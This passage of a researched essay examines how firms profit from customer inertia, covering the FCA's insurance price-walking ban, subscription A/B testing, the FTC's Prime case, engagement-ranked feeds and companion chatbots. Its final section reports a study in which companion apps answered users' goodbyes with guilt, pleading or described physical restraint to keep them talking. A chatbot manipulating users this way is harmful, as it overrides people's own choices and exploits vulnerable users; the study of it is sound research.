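Firms said they raised renewal prices mainly to recover new-customer discounts. That explains why a renewal costs more than a first policy, but not why many firms, as the FCA found, let the price keep rising after a customer had paid the discount back. In the invented example, the insurer breaks even on the average passive customer in the third year, then takes another £134 over the next two years, far more than it needs to cover its £15 loss on a shopper.

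The FCA allowed for such discounts by setting its threshold for a high price at a level that would let firms recover a typical discount over time. It also pointed out that margins could not even out between customers, because frequent switchers keep getting discounts and customers who stay pay for them.

Firms had a better case on profits, as the FCA found no evidence that they were excessive overall. On an average home insurance premium of £231, insurers made about £8 in profit from the insurance itself, or £25 once add-ons, investments and other income were included. Motor insurers made £2 from the insurance and £47 in total. But the five home insurers with the largest proportions of customers paying high margins also had the highest operating profit margins, a pattern the FCA did not find in motor insurance.

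Much of the money went on competing for customers. Insurers, intermediaries and price comparison sites spent about £2.3 billion a year on commission, advertising and other costs of winning business, and for home insurers these costs came to 29% of premiums. Customers who avoided high prices had to spend time searching and switching, and in the FCA's survey they valued that effort at £38 a year for home insurance and £42 for motor. Price walking therefore added to selling costs and customers' effort, even though it left insurers with ordinary profits.

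Charging customers different prices can help poorer people if the lower prices let them buy something they could not otherwise afford. The FCA looked for this effect and found no sign of it. Customers on low incomes did not pay lower margins, and very few people said they would give up insurance if prices rose across the market.

### What the boards were watching

The 2018 review also found that in many firms the board and executive committee were too distant from pricing to be sure that it treated customers fairly. When the FCA asked who was ultimately responsible for a pricing mistake, staff at many firms named more than one person. Firms' rules for referring decisions upwards were generally based on the effect on profit or premium income, not the effect on customers.

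Reports to managers often consisted of graphs and tables with little or no commentary. Many firms had no suitable way to identify customers with unusually high margins. Some were already reducing those margins but could not always tell the FCA how many customers this affected, how much those customers were overpaying or when the reductions would finish.

All 18 firms had a policy on vulnerable customers, but they mainly used it in call centres, where staff might notice that a caller was confused or recently bereaved. They rarely applied it to prices. Many said doing so was difficult because age was the only sign of vulnerability they could easily see in their data. Yet their pricing models used far more information than age to predict who would renew.

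Data bought from outside suppliers posed a similar problem. The FCA asked firms how they knew this data did not discriminate by race or another legally protected characteristic, and many could not answer without first asking the supplier. The FCA found no direct discrimination, but some of the data might have contained factors related to ethnicity.

A year later, boards and pricing committees were still mostly looking at complaints, claims and service feedback, though some had begun to consider how prices affected different groups of customers. In some firms, the board's information packs listed measures that would be included in future. A few firms gave the FCA no evidence that they had developed any such measures. Firms didn't need new statistical methods for this, because they already estimated each customer's cost and likely behaviour to set prices and could have used the same records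 to see who was paying the most above cost.

### From first warnings to a ban

In 2016 the FCA published three papers that raised concerns about insurance pricing. One introduced a rule that, from 2017, required renewal letters to show the previous year's premium. The FCA later estimated that this saved customers £185 million a year. In another, on firms' growing stores of personal data, the FCA warned that older or vulnerable people might pay more for reasons unrelated to risk or cost. The FCA then began the review of 18 home insurance firms.

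In May 2018 the insurance industry's two main trade bodies, the Association of British Insurers and the British Insurance Brokers' Association, published guidance on pricing, as the FCA noted when it announced its market study. That September the charity Citizens Advice made a super-complaint about loyalty pricing in five markets, including home insurance. A super-complaint lets a recognised consumer body ask the authorities to examine a whole market.

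On 31 October 2018 the FCA released its review and launched the market study. The same day, the FCA (2018) told insurers' chief executives by letter to act at once on any findings that applied to their firms and to be able to show how they had concluded that their prices treated customers fairly.

The review had relied on average margins for types of customer, calculated with rough assumptions about costs. The market study needed records of individual policies. Unlike bank accounts, insurance policies have no common numbering system, so the FCA had to work out with each firm how to follow a policy from one year to the next. To calculate the margin a past customer had paid, the FCA also needed the insurer's estimate, made when it sold the policy, of expected claims. Some insurers had not kept these estimates, so the FCA asked them to rerun their old models on the old data.

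The interim findings came out in October 2019, the final report in September 2020 and the rules in May 2021. The ban took effect on 1 January 2022, more than five years after the first warnings and more than three years after the letter to chief executives. Later data show that average margins still rose with tenure between 2019 and 2021, so neither the letter nor the industry's own guidance had ended price walking.

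### How the rule works

Since January 2022, an insurer may not offer a renewing home or motor customer a higher price than it would offer the same person as a new customer with the same house or car and the same risk. The FCA calls this new-customer price the *equivalent new business price*, and the rule also covers add-ons. Insurers can still raise prices at renewal when the expected cost of claims rises, provided they also raise them for equivalent new customers.

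The rule protects passive customers by tying their renewal price to the price for new customers, who often compare quotes and will go elsewhere if an insurer charges them too much. The insurer can therefore no longer offer a bargain to people who shop around and recover the cost from those who don't. It also cannot use a retention model, however accurate, to add an individual surcharge for someone who will renew anyway.

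Alongside the price rule, the FCA required insurers to let customers cancel auto-renewal through at least the same channels they could use to buy the policy. Insurers also had to report prices by length of tenure, and a senior manager had to attest each year that the firm was complying. In June 2025 the FCA began consulting on whether to drop the attestation.

### What changed after the ban

Chan, Maxwell and two colleagues at the FCA (2025) assessed the regulator's own rule in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They examined prices from 2019 to early 2024 at 16 home and 13 motor insurance firms. In both markets, they found that margins rose much less steeply with customer tenure after the ban than before it.

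Before the ban, existing home insurance customers paid £95.38 more on average than new ones. Afterwards the gap was £49.17. It narrowed almost entirely because the average price for new customers rose from £176.64 to £222.36. The average for existing customers hardly changed, from £272.02 to £271.53, but this was a substantial fall in real terms because inflation was so high.

The remaining £49.17 is a difference between the raw averages of two groups whose homes, risks and cover differ, so it doesn't establish that insurers are still price walking. Raw averages can also mislead in motor insurance. Before the ban, existing motor customers paid £20.76 *less* than new ones on average, but they were also much safer drivers to insure. The FCA's technical annex to the evaluation (2025) repeats a like-for-like comparison from the market study, in which customers with a typical level of risk paid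 an average of £285 if they were new and £370 if they had stayed for more than five years. After the ban, the raw gap in motor insurance grew to £109.19, which Chan and colleagues count as a success because low-risk existing customers were no longer paying as if they were new.

A gap can also remain when every customer renews at the new-customer price. Suppose an insurer signs up 50 bargain hunters at £200 each and 50 people who chose a £300 policy for its brand or service. The average new customer pays £250. A year later, 20 of the bargain hunters and 45 of the others renew at unchanged prices, so the average renewing customer pays £269. Firms gave the FCA explanations of this kind. They may apply different margins to different groups of customers, and if the groups with higher margins stay longer, the average margin rises with tenure even though the firm follows the rule.

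This does not prove that price walking has stopped, either. For a few groups of policies, margins still rose with tenure after Chan and colleagues had allowed for characteristics such as age and location. FCA supervisors looked into firms whose data showed such trends and generally concluded that the firm had a valid explanation or had made a technical error, such as failing to update the price when a customer's details changed. Such errors were common, and firms compensated the customers affected. The evaluation only summarises the firms' explanations, so outsiders cannot check them.

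It is harder to tell whether the ban lowered prices overall, because it applied to every firm at once and left no unaffected group for comparison. Some firms had price walked more than others, so Chan and colleagues sorted policies by insurer, seller, sales channel and type of cover, and measured how steeply margins in each group had risen with tenure before 2022. If the ban lowered prices, they should have fallen furthest, relative to what they would otherwise have been, in the groups where margins had risen most steeply. Prices in the groups had moved in parallel before the ban, which makes the comparison more credible.

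In motor insurance the method gives an average reduction of £6.63 per policy, a little over 1% of the price. With 27.9 million policies a year, that is worth about £185 million annually and £1.6 billion over ten years. The uncertainty range is £0.68 to £12.59 per policy, or £163 million to £3.0 billion over the decade. The FCA had forecast savings of £4.2 billion across both markets, including £2.5 billion from motor insurance. Its original forecast was £3.7 billion, which it corrected after finding a mistake in its code, according to its page on the market study. Compulsory excesses, the part of each claim that customers must pay themselves, also rose on motor policies after the ban, though Chan and colleagues could not tell whether the ban caused this.

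In home insurance they found no statistically significant effect on prices. The effect may have been too small for the method to detect, or competition may have been too weak to produce one, since the ten largest home insurers have about 80% of their market, compared with 65% in motor insurance. The method compares groups of policies with one another, so it would also miss any price change that affected all of them equally. The period also included the pandemic, a surge in repair costs and a new general duty on financial firms to deliver good outcomes for customers.

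An average also does not show who gained. Long-standing customers now pay less than they would have done, while newcomers have lost some of their cheapest deals. Chan and colleagues had records of policies but not of people's circumstances, so they could not tell how many of those who gained were vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around and how many were wealthy people who had never bothered. Those who lost out may include people on tight budgets who used to switch every year.

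Chan and colleagues also describe two ways firms might get round the rule. In *brand cycling*, a company with several brands keeps one cheap until it has attracted enough customers, then raises that brand's price for everyone and lets its new sales fall while another brand offers the low prices. In *tiered pricing*, it renames an existing policy "Gold" and launches a cheaper "Bronze" version for newcomers. The number of basic "essentials" car policies on the comparison site Go.Compare almost tripled after the ban, but household budgets were also under pressure, and many people may simply have wanted cheaper cover. Under either strategy, customers who stay put can pay more than those who shop around. Yet each pays what a newcomer to the same policy would pay, so checking renewal prices against the benchmark would not reveal the problem.

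## How subscription testing favours forgotten payments and difficult exits

A subscription company can profit from passive customers without the statistical models that insurers needed to find people who would put up with a higher price. It shows everybody the same page, and those who read it carelessly or don't get round to cancelling pay more than they meant to.

Companies often develop these subscription pages through A/B testing. The website randomly shows each visitor either the current page or a new version, and the company keeps the new version only if it scores better. Over enough rounds, this process optimises the page for that score much as training optimises a model, even though people wrote every version.

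### One round of selection

Suppose a retailer sells a delivery membership that costs £10 a month after a free trial. Its checkout has a large button marked "Get free delivery", which also starts the trial. A designer proposes a clearer page with the price on the button and an equally large button for declining. The retailer shows each page to 100,000 shoppers, with these invented results.

| | Existing page | Clearer page |
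|---|---|---|
| Joined on purpose | 3,000 | 2,900 |
| Joined without realising | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sign-ups recorded | 4,000 | 3,000 |

The retailer sees only the bottom row, where the clearer page gets a quarter fewer sign-ups, so the team drops it. Careful statistics don't prevent this. With so many shoppers, chance would seldom produce a gap of more than about 160, so an analyst will correctly report that the difference is real. But the analyst can't tell from the sign-up totals that 900 of the 1,000 missing members never meant to join.

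A longer test would not help the clearer page either. It starts with fewer members of both kinds, so if each kind cancels at the same rate on both pages, it never catches up. It can win only if confused customers eventually cost the retailer money, for example by demanding refunds or shopping elsewhere.

Testing can also favour cancellation pages that make leaving difficult. Suppose a page is scored by the share of people who click "cancel" but remain members. The score rises when a discount changes someone's mind, but also when someone gives up on the third screen or closes the page thinking they have cancelled.

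The retailer doesn't have to predict who is passive. Two customers who visit on the same day may see identical pages but pay different amounts over time.

### Card replacement as a forced decision

Measuring what forgotten payments are worth requires knowing which subscribers would leave if they thought about it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses card replacements, which make many people think about it. When a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card, the subscriber usually has to give the service the new details, or the subscription ends instead of renewing automatically.

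They used US payment-card records from 2017 to 2021 for ten large subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. Their data agreement prevented them from naming the services. They followed accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. The services lost an average of 2% of their original subscribers in an ordinary month, but 8% in each of the two months around a card replacement. The true jump is sharper, because the records don't date the replacement exactly, which spreads the jump over two months.

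Some of these people might have moved the subscription to another card, although their spending on fuel and groceries soon returned to its old level, so they had not abandoned the account. Others may have let a subscription lapse by accident. About a fifth of the accounts that stopped paying for two months or more later resumed. An error in the other direction is also possible, because some services can obtain the new card details automatically, so their subscribers never have to decide whether to keep paying.

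### Forgetting and finding it hard to leave

Einav and colleagues explain the pattern with two models. In both, a subscriber's net benefit v is what the service is worth to her this month minus its price, and it drifts over time:

v(t) = ρ × v(t − 1) + a random change.

The parameter ρ sets how much of last month's benefit carries over. A subscriber joins when v is positive and would ideally leave once it turns negative.

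In the inattention model, a subscriber reviews her subscription in any given month with probability λ, and otherwise pays without thinking. She always reviews it when her card changes. The average estimate of λ is 0.18, so a subscriber who no longer wants the service takes five or six months on average to cancel. For one service λ is only 0.045, which makes the average wait about 22 months.

In the switching-cost model, she pays attention every month, but the hassle of acting costs her κ. In an ordinary month she cancels only if v falls below −κ, and when her card changes she renews only if v is above κ. If the price is £10 and κ is £4, she normally keeps paying until the service is worth less than £6 to her. After a card change, she re-enters her details only if it is worth more than £14.

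The researchers then calculated how long the same subscribers would have stayed without these frictions. On average, inattention raised revenue by 87%, and switching costs raised it by 120%. The effects varied widely between services. In the inattention model, the least affected service earned 14% more than it would have from fully attentive subscribers. The most affected earned 230% more, because people kept it for an average of 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

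Unlike the English water data, the card records cannot separate the two causes. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more. They cite earlier research that compared the two and a survey in which nearly 90% of consumers underestimated their monthly subscription spending, but they call this evidence circumstantial.

The best remedy depends on whether customers keep paying mainly because they forget, in which case reminders would help most, or because cancelling is a hassle, in which case an easier exit would. Ending every subscription unless the customer renews it would help in either case, but satisfied customers would also have to renew. The researchers estimate that requiring customers to make this choice every six months would remove 45% of the extra revenue in the inattention model and 48% in the hassle model. They suggest a narrower rule could apply only to accounts that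 nobody has used for some time.

Some evidence suggests that the revenue from inertia comes disproportionately from people who manage money badly. About 1.4% of the consumers had at some point used their card to borrow cash, an expensive form of credit that the researchers treat as a sign of low financial sophistication. These people were less attentive, and their ratio of actual revenue to revenue without inertia was 75% larger on average. But the researchers found no meaningful differences linked to the demographics of the areas where people shopped.

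A service can earn this revenue without treating forgetful subscribers worse than others. The estimates show how much it stands to gain from designs that keep people forgetful, although services that lost this revenue might raise their prices. The calculation also covers only people who signed up, so it leaves out anyone who didn't because they expected the automatic renewal.

### The readers who stayed away

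In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) randomised the trial offers that about 1.4 million readers saw at a large European newspaper's paywall in 2018. Some trials became paid subscriptions unless the reader cancelled, while others ended unless the reader chose to continue. The offers also varied in length (two or four weeks) and price (free or €0.99). After the trial, a subscription cost everyone €19.99 a month for two months and then €34.99 a month. The researchers tracked subscriptions until April 2020, counting any contract with the newspaper, not just the one on offer.

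During the trial period, 35% fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. Afterwards the newspaper gained from inertia, and for several months readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer spent more days as subscribers than the others. By about a year after the trial, that advantage had reversed. Over the trial and the following 20 months, 23% fewer of the readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer subscribed at any point.

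The apparent winner therefore depends on when the test stops and what it counts.

| When the test ends | What it counts | Which offer looks better |
|---|---|---|
| End of the trial | Readers who subscribed | Auto-cancelling; auto-renewal attracted 35% fewer |
| First months after the trial | Days subscribed, among all readers shown an offer | Auto-renewing, by 20% to 38% |
| First months after the trial | Conversion to a paid subscription, among trial takers only | Auto-renewing, by 1,200% |
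| 20 months after the trial | Days subscribed that month | Auto-cancelling |
| 20 months after the trial | Everyone who ever subscribed | Auto-cancelling; auto-renewal attracted 23% fewer |

A team that ran the test for six or eight weeks and counted paying subscribers would have chosen automatic renewal. If it had looked only at people who accepted a trial, the case would have seemed overwhelming. The 1,200% figure is misleading because it leaves out readers put off by the auto-renewing offer, as well as those who declined the auto-cancelling trial and later bought a different subscription.

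It is less clear that the newspaper would have regretted the choice. Total revenue stayed slightly higher under automatic renewal throughout the 20 months, by about 2.5 cents for every reader who saw an offer. That is not trivial when average revenue was only about 29 cents per reader, but by month 16 the difference was no longer statistically significant. A longer test might have shown a loss, since by the end fewer readers in the auto-renewal groups were still subscribing.

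Miller and colleagues fitted a model to find out who had avoided the offer. It divides people into those who cancel when they want to and those who often fail to, and it assumes that people who often fail are either fully aware of this or completely unaware. On their main estimate, 46% of readers often fail to cancel, with an 85% chance each month of failing to cancel a subscription they no longer want. That is close to the inattention Einav and colleagues found in the card data. About 92% of the readers who often fail to cancel know this about themselves, and many of them therefore turn down auto-renewing offers.

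The remaining 8% fare worse. Because the others stay away, people unaware of their own inertia are up to five times as common among those who accept automatic renewal as in the population. More than half of the readers who stayed subscribed through automatic renewal didn't visit the website in the two weeks after the trial.

The researchers also tested whether the newspaper could have targeted these people. They simulated a policy that used each reader's earlier browsing to choose the most profitable offer. Predicted naivety was only a weak guide to who would be most profitable on automatic renewal. That is reassuring about this newspaper, but it had only two weeks of browsing history, far less information than a British insurer had about a renewing customer.

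Readers in this experiment could protect themselves because the newspaper told them the renewal terms before they signed up. Someone who doesn't know that she has bought a subscription can't plan for its renewal.

### What the US regulator alleged about Amazon Prime

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon in 2023 over Prime, a membership that covers delivery, video and other services for $14.99 a month or $139 a year. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction* (2023) alleges that Amazon enrolled millions of people without their consent and kept the designs that caused this because clearer ones reduced subscriptions. The complaint is one side's account, though it draws heavily on Amazon's internal documents.

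According to the complaint, Amazon judged its Prime department by the number of subscribers and a separate design department partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. Researchers in the design department found that some shoppers joined Prime when they thought they were only choosing free delivery.

In 2018 an Amazon team tested a clearer page on a small group of US shoppers. The team changed the button that started the membership from "Get FREE two-day shipping" to "Start your 30-day FREE trial". It also replaced the link "Continue without fast, free shipping" with "No Thanks", and moved the price and the automatic renewal out of the small print. Subscriptions fell, though the public version of the complaint omits the figures. When the two departments met that September, they mainly discussed how many sign-ups Amazon would give up to prevent unintended ones. The Prime department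 opposed any change that would lower its numbers and ended the project.

The FTC says that the following year a senior executive told staff to make the page as clear as they could without reducing sign-ups. On the invented figures above, that instruction would rule out the clearer page, no matter how many accidental sign-ups it prevented.

An internal memo in 2020 pointed out that Amazon tested each proposal against the existing page, so removing a confusing feature always looked like a loss. It proposed considering customers' trust instead. In September 2020, Amazon introduced clearer buttons and a more visible price across the United States. Subscriptions fell, and by November Prime was on course to miss its financial goals. In December, the FTC alleges, executives decided to restore the earlier design.

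The complaint describes a similar score for cancellations. People could join with one or two clicks, but cancelling online from a computer took at least six clicks through four pages with fifteen options. Amazon named the process "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War, and measured its success by how many cancellations it prevented. An internal working group warned that some people left partway through, wrongly believing that they had cancelled. The FTC also says that some people who started the process but remained members used no Prime service in the next 30 days. The complaint's figure for this group is not public, but whether people use Prime afterwards is a better sign of whether they wanted to stay than the fact that they remained members.

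Amazon disputed this picture. Sisco and Day (2025) reported in *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC’s Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* that the company's lawyer told the jury unintended sign-ups affected only a small portion of customers. The lawyer also said that cancelling took about 40 seconds before Amazon simplified the process in 2023, and 21 to 24 seconds afterwards. An average cancellation time leaves out people who gave up before finishing. The think tank ITIF (2023) dismissed the case as resting mainly on four extra clicks, a criticism that addresses cancellation but not the sign-up experiments.

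A fall in sign-ups during these experiments does not show how many of the missing customers would have joined by mistake. Some may have wanted Prime until they saw the price, which is a reason to show it. Others may have overlooked a less prominent offer. To tell these groups apart, Amazon needed to know whether people used the service and why they later cancelled. The FTC says Amazon had such evidence, including a survey of people who had left and an internal estimate of how many subscribers did not know they had joined. The public complaint omits both results. At the trial, an expert for the FTC estimated that 40 million people were enrolled without consent, according to The Star's *Amazon trial begins on FTC claims it duped Prime subscribers* (2025).

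### What the court decided

The court decided only part of this. On 17 September 2025, the judge ruled that the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA), a US law on subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels, covers Prime. The judge also found that Amazon had broken that law by collecting customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms. The final order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington repeats this finding.

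According to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025), the judge left the jury to decide whether the terms were clear enough, whether customers had given informed consent, and whether cancelling was simple. The parties settled on the fourth day of the trial, so no court ruled on whether Amazon had kept confusing designs because they scored better.

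Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, which does not amount to admitting the allegations. According to the FTC, the total is made up of a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million people affected by unwanted enrolment or obstructed cancellation. Split equally, the refunds would be about $43 per person, less than the price of three months' membership. Amazon must also give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime, disclose the terms and let people cancel in the same way they joined.

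According to the complaint, Prime's subscription fees total $25 billion a year, so the whole settlement equals about five weeks of fees. Nobody outside the case can say whether Amazon paid more than it had earned from unwanted memberships, because the figures needed for that comparison are missing. A firm that cares only about profit would make the same choice again if it had earned more than it paid.

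### Subscription rules in the US and the UK

The settlement binds only Amazon. In 2024 the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have required firms to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining, but a federal appeals court overturned it in 2025, before the Amazon trial. The FTC could still bring individual cases under ROSCA and its general powers against unfair and deceptive practices, and Transport Topics' *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* mentions recent lawsuits against Uber and the gym chain LA Fitness. But individual cases can take years, and by the FTC's account, Amazon first tested clearer sign-up pages seven or eight years before it settled.

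*UK PM plans end to ‘subscription traps’* (Mann, 2026) reports that the UK's new general rules on subscriptions will require clearer information before people sign up, regular reminders and easier cancellation. Customers will also get 14 days to cancel after a trial or a long contract renews. The government estimates that people in the UK spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want. The rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the regulations that supply much of the detail, *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), were still a draft in early December 2026.

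The UK rules combine reminders with an easier exit, so they don't depend on whether forgetting or hassle matters more. But subscriptions will still renew unless customers cancel. Einav and colleagues modelled the opposite default, in which subscriptions end unless customers choose every six months to continue, so their estimate of a nearly 50% cut in the extra revenue doesn't apply to reminders. Firms will also be able to test the reminders, and a firm that keeps whichever permitted wording leads to the fewest cancellations could end up with one that hardly anyone notices.

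The rules also cover only contracts made from January 2027, and the draft guidance excludes utilities, telecoms and financial services, according to Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027*. The UK already has about 155 million active subscriptions, and someone who has been paying for a forgotten one since 2022 will have no right to a reminder under the new rules.

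## How feeds and companion apps learn to hold people who would rather stop

Users of a free video feed lose time, not money, through inertia. Someone who opens the app for ten minutes and is still scrolling an hour later has let a default continue, much like a subscriber who never gets round to cancelling. But the scroller has a chance to stop every few seconds, and each time she doesn't, the system gets more data about what keeps her there.

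### How a feed picks the next post

A platform that ranks by engagement predicts what a user will do with each post it could show. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) explains that Twitter's system made ten such predictions in April 2023, including whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it or linger on it for at least two minutes. According to a 2021 report cited in the paper, TikTok's system predicted how long the user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Such systems typically multiply each prediction by a weight, add up the results and put the posts with the highest totals at the top.

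Suppose a feed scores each video by adding the number of minutes a user is predicted to watch to five times the probability that she will like it. A cooking lesson with a predicted watch time of one minute and a 10% chance of a like scores 1.5. A clip of strangers arguing, with a predicted watch time of 1.6 minutes and a 2% chance of a like, scores 1.7, so the feed shows her the clip. If she watches to the end, the next round of training raises the predicted watch time for similar clips, for her and for people who behave like her.

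Return visits shape the feed more slowly, through A/B tests in which platforms compare ranking systems to find the ones that retain users best. These tests form an outer selection loop like the one Krueger and colleagues studied.

User inertia affects the training data mostly through watch time. A like takes a deliberate tap, but autoplay starts the next video unless the user prevents it. Endless scroll removes the bottom of the page, where users might have paused, and notifications bring back people who had already left. Watch time rises both when people are enjoying themselves and when they haven't got round to stopping, and both count as success in training.

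### When more time means less value

A platform can misjudge what its users want even if it cares only about their happiness, as Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan show in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping somebody would take the bowl away.

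Kleinberg and colleagues model each user as having two sets of preferences. Her impulsive preferences depend only on the item on the screen, and if that item appeals to her, she moves on to the next without considering whether to stop. Her considered preferences take later consequences into account, and the researchers treat these as what she really wants. They determine her choice only when she feels no impulse to continue.

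After each item there is a probability q that the user, on reflection, still wants more. An item she wants is worth v to her on average, and every item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. With probability p, an item triggers the impulse to see one more. The paper calls p *moreishness*. On reflection she wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. Once she has had enough, impulse carries her through another p/(1 − p), from which she gains nothing. So

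items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

her own valuation = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p).

If that valuation would be negative, she doesn't open the app. In this example, q = 0.9, v = 3 and W = 1, so she wants ten items, and the platform changes only moreishness.

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen | Her own valuation of the session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 19 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 11 |
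| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

A platform that maximises time spent will keep moving down this table until just before the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the user's valuation is exactly zero at the setting with the longest sessions. The platform sees engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero, as when a heavy user suddenly deletes her account.

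Session lengths would not reveal the problem any earlier. Suppose the platform had kept p at zero and offered material that she wanted, on reflection, to keep viewing for 19 items. Its records would show the same session length, but she would value the session at 38 instead of 11.

Engagement can still be a reasonable guide to users' welfare. The paper proves that maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare if nothing on offer is very moreish and everything has roughly equal value. Moreish material may also be better, in which case the time users spend and the value they place on it rise together for a while before diverging.

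The user in this model is protected because she can judge in advance how a visit will turn out. Someone who underestimates how much she will scroll is not. At p = 0.96 she would open the app anyway, see 34 items and end up worse off by 4, and the platform would record its longest session yet. Kleinberg and colleagues don't model her, but the newspaper experiment suggests that such people exist. Moreishness also differs between people, so a personalised feed can learn what each user finds hard to leave and get the most extra time from those who are worst at stopping.

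The model suggests some checks. A platform could ask people how long they had meant to stay and compare the answer with how long they did. At p = 0.9, a user who wants 10 items sees 19, and the gap of 9 is evidence of moreishness that session length alone would not provide. Break reminders should also have more effect on a moreish feed. If one item in ten is a break screen with no impulsive pull, p falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the unwanted extra falls from nine items to about four. At p = 0.5, the same reminders would reduce the extra by less than 0.2 items.

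### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and were not told to look for differences between the two feeds. For each tweet, they reported the emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

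The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary).

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
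| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own randomised experiments, engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Users said they only slightly preferred the tweets it chose to a plain list of recent tweets, and they liked its political selections less than those in the plain list. These differences were modest, and the slight overall preference for the engagement feed counts against any claim that it simply made everyone's experience worse. Users also felt slightly happier on it, as well as angrier, sadder and more anxious.

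The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted to see more like them. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A variant that broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets avoided most of this problem. The exercise can't show what a platform could do with all its tweets, because the researchers had only about twenty per person to rank, and half of those had already been picked for engagement.

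The audit covered one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. It may understate the algorithm's influence, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, and posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed. Its results are averages over all users, so they don't show whether the ranking is worse for people who struggle to log off.

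Longer experiments have found less. A 2023 study by Guess and colleagues of the ranking algorithms on Facebook and Instagram measured hostility between political camps two weeks to three months after the experiment began, and found no significant effect. Milli and colleagues point out that such an experiment misses one route to harm, in which a ranking algorithm rewards angry posts and everybody learns to write them.

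### Companion apps at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps offer friendship, romance or emotional support from a chatbot. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so longer conversations tend to earn them more. Some users clearly signal that they want to stop by saying goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that, across three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained at least one of 60 common farewell phrases. Among the longest conversations, more than half did.

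The researchers had the language model GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a farewell from a fixed list, such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times on each of six popular apps, using fresh conversations or accounts, and two people classified the apps' replies to the farewells.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells | Share |
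|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The five apps other than Flourish, a wellness app, average 37.4%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, tempted the user with something worth staying for, demanded an answer or described physically holding the user back.

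A separate experiment measured the effect on people. After a 15-minute chat with a GPT-4 companion built for the study, 1,161 US adults sent a farewell and received either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. Those who got the polite goodbye sent 0.23 more messages on average and stayed another 16 seconds. Those told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" sent 3.6 messages and stayed 98 seconds. The other four tactics drew between 0.9 and 1.6 messages and kept people for 42 to 63 seconds.

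The ratios look enormous because the control group wrote almost nothing. Much of the extra conversation was also people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the chats that continued and found that 75% of the participants in them said again that they were going, often politely. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people went on, but enjoyment did not. A system that counts messages would still record the repeated goodbyes as engagement.

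The study doesn't establish whether the apps learned this behaviour or somebody scripted it. De Freitas and colleagues infer that it is the apps' default because it appeared after only four exchanges, but a default can have several causes. A developer may have instructed the companion to keep people talking. Users create many of the characters on Character.ai, and some may have written clingy ones. A language model can also imitate the many fictional partners in its training text who resist goodbyes. Or training on conversation length may have rewarded replies that delayed goodbyes. To separate these causes, a developer could keep the character's instructions fixed and compare the model's replies before and after training it for engagement.

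Flourish's clean record suggests that incentives matter. The company is a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. But Flourish is only one app, and it differs from the others in both its purpose and how it makes money. The researchers also didn't vary how lonely or fragile the simulated users seemed, so the audit can't show whether any app gives its worst replies only to vulnerable people.

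In a final experiment, participants who saw manipulative farewells reported a stronger intention to abandon the app and criticise it to others, especially when the language was needy or coercive. People may not act on these intentions. If they do, a system scored over months could learn to drop the pleading and the threats. It would be less likely to drop the promise of "one more thing", which held people longest and provoked a negative reaction from only 4% of those who carried on talking.

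### What EU investigators found

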